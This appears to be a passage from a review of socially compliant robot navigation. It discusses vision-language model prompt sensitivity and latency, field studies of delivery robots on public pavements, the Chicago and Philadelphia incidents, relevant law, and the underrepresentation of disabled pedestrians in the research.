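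The models' answers also vary with wording unrelated to manners. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) asked GPT-4o what a robot should do in each of 60 images. GPT-4o matched the human annotators on 36 images when told to compete against humans, and on 30 when told to compete against other AI systems. The best of ten prompts, which also asked it to explain its reasoning, reached 38. With so few images, some of these differences may be chance. Small models, retrained with each wording, varied more, and one matched the annotators on anywhere from 16 to 30 images.

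A model can differ from the annotators without being wrong. In one scene in *E-SocialNav* (2026), a model recommended stopping where the annotator had chosen a slow left turn. *E-SocialNav* treats the disagreement as a sign that a universal standard is hard to set.

### Delay at walking speed

A planner needs to update its movements at least ten times a second, but Cai and colleagues put the delay of vision-language models at between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds. In *SocialNav-MoE* (2025), GPT-4o processed 0.212 images per second, or one every 4.7 seconds. If Toyota's robot and an oncoming walker approach each other at a combined 1.7 metres per second, they cover eight metres in that time. Toyota's participants liked the robot to move aside at that distance, but if it queried GPT-4o then, it would get the answer as the two met. The small model from *SocialNav-MoE* took 0.6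 seconds, during which they would cover one metre.

Fang and colleagues' system keeps moving while it waits for the model's answer, which works well for a ladder or a queue because neither changes much in that time. It works less well when two people are walking and talking, or when the robot and an oncoming person are both adjusting to choose a side to pass on. The model also receives only the current image, so it can miss a queue that extends beyond the camera's view.

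*Think When It Matters* (2026) queries the model only when people are near and otherwise relies on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. This reduces the number of queries but not the time each one takes. A robot that waited to query the model until a walker was three metres away would have less than two seconds to get an answer and act on it.

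## Robots on public pavements

Unlike participants in a laboratory study, people on a pavement have not agreed to meet a robot, and they may be carrying shopping, walking a dog or trying to work. Food delivery robots have driven through Milton Keynes in England since 2018, so researchers can observe unstaged encounters there.

### How researchers study robots in public

*Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2022) examines how passers-by reacted to a cleaning robot at a railway station and what conflicts arose. Much research on public robots concentrates on such conflicts or on people who help a robot out of trouble. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) instead examines the more common encounters in which people hardly seem to notice the robot.

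*Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) examines several encounters with delivery robots step by step. Two of the researchers spent three days filming the robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton with two cameras. They ordered goods themselves or followed robots they came across. The robots, run by Starship, are knee-high, have six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. The researchers collected about 12 hours of video and grouped similar moments together. Their method shows how an encounter unfolds but not how common each kind is, because they chose clips that illustrated their points.

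In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) studied a pilot that the city of Pittsburgh ran with the company Kiwibot in 2021. They watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by. Residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot simulated about 1,400 more to create encounters. The city preferred neighbourhoods with wide pavements, and the robots stayed indoors in heavy rain and snow, so the pilot tested them in fairly easy conditions.

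*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes research on mobile robots in busy public streets as limited. In West Hollywood, Marohn recorded whether pedestrians veered, stopped or changed speed in 25 encounters with robots. That is too few to separate the effects of pavement width, crowding and robot speed.

### How people make way

In one of Pelikan and colleagues' clips, a worker delivering food to a restaurant is about to put a traffic cone in front of an open basement door when a robot approaches. The worker looks at it and pulls a trolley back. The robot stops and turns right, and the worker pulls the trolley in further. The robot moves briefly left, then turns right again, towards the trolley, so the worker pulls in the front end as well. The worker puts the cone down only after the robot has passed. The encounter takes about ten seconds, and other pedestrians also change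 course to avoid the robot during that time.

A recording of the robot's path alone would show it passing neatly through a narrow gap, but not that the worker had widened the gap three times. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that people portray delivery robots as fully autonomous, needing no help from those around them.

In another clip, a window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside for a robot. A person would probably have hurried through, but the robot slowed down. The cleaner told it to "hurry up" and nudged it with a foot. An observer who saw only the nudge might have counted it as abuse, although the cleaner had been trying to help the robot pass.

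Groups of people also rearranged themselves. Reeves and colleagues describe a robot driving straight at three people walking together on a wide pavement. The three spread into an arc around it, and the robot braked. Earlier studies of pedestrians found that a lone walker is expected to go around people walking together, but here the group moved around the robot.

On a narrower pavement, two people walking side by side saw a robot coming towards them near a metal post. They moved into single file before they reached the post, then squeezed past it along the kerb. They lined up so early that they seem to have assumed that they, rather than the robot, would have to give way.

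Pelikan and colleagues call all this "accommodation work" and point out that accommodating a robot does not mean accepting it. In one encounter, a person pushing a buggy moved close to the shop fronts to leave room for an oncoming robot. The robot steered around a bin and kept coming towards the shops, so the person had to stop and blew out their cheeks in exasperation while waiting.

According to Reeves and colleagues, people in Britain would normally let someone with a buggy go first where space is tight. In Bicchieri's terms, the fact that the person with the buggy stopped shows only what they did, but their exasperation suggests they thought the robot should have let them go first. In most of the recorded adjustments, people showed no exasperation, so we cannot tell from the videos whether they minded.

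### When a safe stop causes trouble

Braking prevents collisions, but it can confuse people nearby. One pedestrian walked a few metres behind a robot for about 12 seconds. The robot drifted left and slowed, then braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The pedestrian stopped abruptly, with one arm out for balance. The researchers could see nothing in the robot's way except markings on the ground. They filmed many such stops and had to cope with them too.

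At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked after one person had walked quickly across its path. A second person, who had already stopped to let the robot through, apparently took the braking as an offer to go first. They hesitated and set off, but the robot then started moving towards them, and they hurried out of its way. Among pedestrians, stopping for someone often means letting them go first. The robot had stopped for the first person, or simply for an obstacle, but its movement didn't make that clear.

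In a third case, a robot and a pedestrian approached each other head-on. The robot braked, and the pedestrian swung around it at the last moment, almost touching it. The robot turned aside only after the pedestrian had passed. In its original form, Wenzel and Probst's responsibility measure would attribute all of the avoidance to the pedestrian, because a robot that stops directly in someone's path leaves them on course to hit it head-on.

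### Incidents that metrics would miss

On 31 August 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of delivery robots clogging a Chicago pavement, according to 6abc's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The video spread widely, and CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that residents were frustrated by blocked pavements.

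The robots belonged to Coco. In a statement quoted in full in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" that made several robots change route at the same time as they left their station. It apologised to residents and said the robots were back to normal within minutes and it had since corrected the routing and added safeguards. Earlier in the year, one of Coco's robots and one from Serve Robotics had each crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

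Weinberg and colleagues mention that a robot in Pittsburgh blocked a kerb cut, the small ramp that lets wheelchair users move between the road and the pavement. This happened in a pilot before the one they studied, and they do not report a reply from the operator.

The table compares these incidents with two of the encounters from the British videos.

| Incident | Expectation it broke | What standard metrics would probably record |
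|---|---|---|
| Cluster of robots in Chicago | Leave people a way past | Slightly longer journeys for the robots |
| Crashes into bus shelters | Do not hit things | Collisions with objects |
| Robot on a kerb cut | Keep the ramp clear | Nothing, if the robot kept its distance |
| Robot driving towards a buggy | Let the person with the buggy go first | A short minimum distance |
| Sudden stop in front of a follower | Do not stop without a visible reason | Abrupt braking |

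Under the usual metrics, only the bus shelter crashes would clearly count as failures. In Chicago, each robot could have kept well away from the runner, hit nobody and later reached its destination. These metrics also score one robot at a time, but the obstruction involved several. Coco attributed it to the routing of the fleet, which a test of a single robot's planner would not cover. An evaluator would need to measure how much of the pavement remained free and for how long.

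The kerb cut is an even harder case for distance metrics. A robot could block the ramp while standing two metres from a wheelchair user, outside their personal space. Measuring path irregularity would also miss the problem, because someone who is waiting makes no unnecessary turns. Measuring waiting time would help only if the evaluator knew that the person was waiting for the robot and had no other way up.

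Another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh rated a robot 5 out of 5 for safety after she and her carer met it on a road crossing and stopped halfway to see whether it would cross too. She explained that "it will stop until you move". Her comment helps explain why a designer might make a robot stop and wait near people. But the same behaviour could trap her if the robot stopped on the only ramp.

Some researchers use metrics designed for street conflicts. Weinberg and colleagues review a study at Northern Arizona University that recorded evasive manoeuvres, such as swerving and stopping, and post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Pedestrians and cyclists often changed course to avoid the robots, and cyclists had slightly more trouble. These measures would detect a pedestrian swerving around a robot but not a wheelchair user waiting at a ramp.

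### Putting the norm into law

According to Weinberg and colleagues, Pennsylvania defined delivery robots as "pedestrians", which appears to give them the same rights as people on foot. This definition lets robots use the pavement but does not settle who gives way when a robot meets a person, since pedestrians normally work that out between themselves. It also raised the question of whether robots could sue property owners over impassable pavements.

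Other rules give robots duties towards people. A 2017 Florida law gives delivery robots the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but requires them to yield to pedestrians and not to interfere with them unreasonably. This is much closer to what people expect, but it leaves the main terms open to interpretation. The robot that braked head-on in front of a pedestrian had arguably yielded, although the pedestrian still had to go around it. The law also doesn't specify a distance or time at which interference becomes unreasonable.

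Some vagueness in the law is useful, because blocking someone for ten seconds matters less on a wide pavement than at a kerb cut. But a robot's planner needs a definite threshold, and if the law doesn't set one, the company has to choose it. Pedestrians then can't easily find out what the company chose.

An exact number can also be wrong. At public meetings during the Pittsburgh pilot, members of a local task force on disabilities objected to a rule that allowed up to an hour to move an electric scooter that was blocking a pavement. A wheelchair user may be stuck for the whole hour, even if the limit may seem reasonable to someone who can step around the scooter. If the same limit had applied to delivery robots, the Chicago cluster would have complied, since Coco says it cleared within minutes.

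Cities may also have limited power to set stricter terms. Weinberg and colleagues note that governments above the local level often regulate delivery robots, and that state laws can override local ones. Pittsburgh ran its pilot partly to prepare for robots that the state had already legalised.

In 2026, most regulations still had no category for robots that have to share a pavement with strangers. MassRobotics, which held a workshop on public robots in Boston in September 2025, says most existing regulations treat them as "products, vehicles, or pilots".

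A case in Philadelphia in October 2026 raised the question of whether pedestrians or robots have to make room for the other. Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that a retired professor stood in front of an Avride delivery robot to protest against the loss of delivery jobs. Police told her to move and arrested her when she refused. She faces one charge of disorderly conduct, which she reportedly plans to contest. The article includes no comment from Avride.

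Wilkins asks who is responsible for ensuring that privately owned robots have room on public pavements. The charge may not settle this, because it concerns the woman's conduct rather than the robot's right of way. Standard metrics would record the event as a delay or a timeout. They could not record her objection, which was to the robot's presence rather than its movement.

### The operators' case

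Operators can argue that their robots make large numbers of deliveries, injure few people and have remote staff to deal with problems. Starship's service has spread from Milton Keynes to at least five other places in Britain. Delivery robots are usually light and slow. Kiwibot's robots each weighed 34 pounds (15 kilograms) without cargo and had a top speed of 6.4 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking pace.

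Delivery robots have become smaller and slower since a 2021 pilot in four American cities, according to a consultant who worked on it and is cited in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). She once saw two of them block each other outside a Miami restaurant until one backed out.

The Pittsburgh pilot gives this case some support. In its later phase, a remote operator monitored the robots without a colleague walking beside them, and staff in the neighbourhood came out when a robot got stuck. Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near-collisions in 25 hours. However, the routes were quiet, and at the 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as about one every eight hours.

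The pilot's incident log covers a longer period and lists 17 incidents. The paper's breakdown accounts for 15 of them:

- seven people kicked a robot
- three people flipped one over or threw it into a skip
- three people vandalised one, for example with graffiti
- one robot collided with a vehicle
- one robot collided with a seated café customer

Thirteen of these 15 are things people did to robots. The list does not include the minor inconveniences that the researchers saw robots cause people. For example, a woman whose two dogs were barking at a robot stepped into the road to give it more space. A cyclist had to swerve around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. A low injury rate would be good evidence that a robot is unlikely to hurt people, but it would not capture how the robot affected anyone in this scene. Even a metric that recorded every reaction to the robot could miss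 the cyclist, who was reacting to the woman.

### People who never agreed to take part

MassRobotics describes public robots as operating among "non-consenting members of the public". The customer who orders lunch and the café that loads the robot have chosen to deal with it, but the worker with the trolley made no such choice and gained nothing by helping it through.

Some critics regard this help as free labour. Weinberg and colleagues cite a study in Estonia, where pedestrians freed delivery robots from heavy snow and some people on social media complained that the helpers were working for the company without pay. In Pittsburgh, people lifted robots out of cracks and moved equipment for them. Late in the pilot, a robot caught in a grate sounded a siren and displayed the words "HELP ME". A woman pushed it free with her foot. When its screen showed a thank-you message, she called this "so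 sweet" and took a photograph.

She helped voluntarily, and her reaction shows that people can enjoy helping. But Weinberg and colleagues ask whether a robot that appeals for help in this way is manipulating passers-by, and whether the company, the city or residents should be responsible for robots that get stuck. A company that relies on help from strangers may have less reason to build robots that can manage without it.

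### Walkers missing from the studies

The people who might find robots hardest to avoid are largely missing from the research. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw anyone with a wheelchair or cane near the robots, and they report that the neighbourhoods lacked racial and socioeconomic diversity. The choice of routes may have contributed. When Kiwibot mapped one neighbourhood, it found much of the area too difficult for the robots because pavements were cracked, obstructed or missing. Someone with limited mobility would also have the least room to get around a robot in those places.

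Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their fieldworkers was disabled and that this shaped what they noticed. They also avoided filming children where possible, for ethical reasons, so their videos show little of how children and robots share a pavement.

Laboratory samples have similar gaps, since several of the hallway studies relied mainly on young adults. Larger samples would not necessarily solve the problem. If one person in 50 used a wheelchair, a random sample of 45 people would include no wheelchair users about 40% of the time. Most of the other samples would include only one or two, too few to estimate what distance or waiting time wheelchair users would accept. Researchers would have to recruit wheelchair users deliberately.

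These omissions matter because many of the adjustments in the videos depend on seeing the robot and stepping aside quickly. People walked along the edge of a kerb, twisted sideways past a lamp post and stopped mid-stride. A wheelchair user cannot do the first two, and a blind pedestrian may not know a robot is coming. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that delivery robots and people with mobility disabilities have similar difficulties on pavements, and that the robots may become obstacles themselves. Where a pavement is broken, a robot and a person with a mobility disability may need the same clear strip.

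Weinberg and colleagues recommend that disabled people take part in designing and testing the robots. Their involvement would affect training as well as evaluation, because a planner trained only on the pedestrians in these videos would have almost no examples of people who could not get out of a robot's way.
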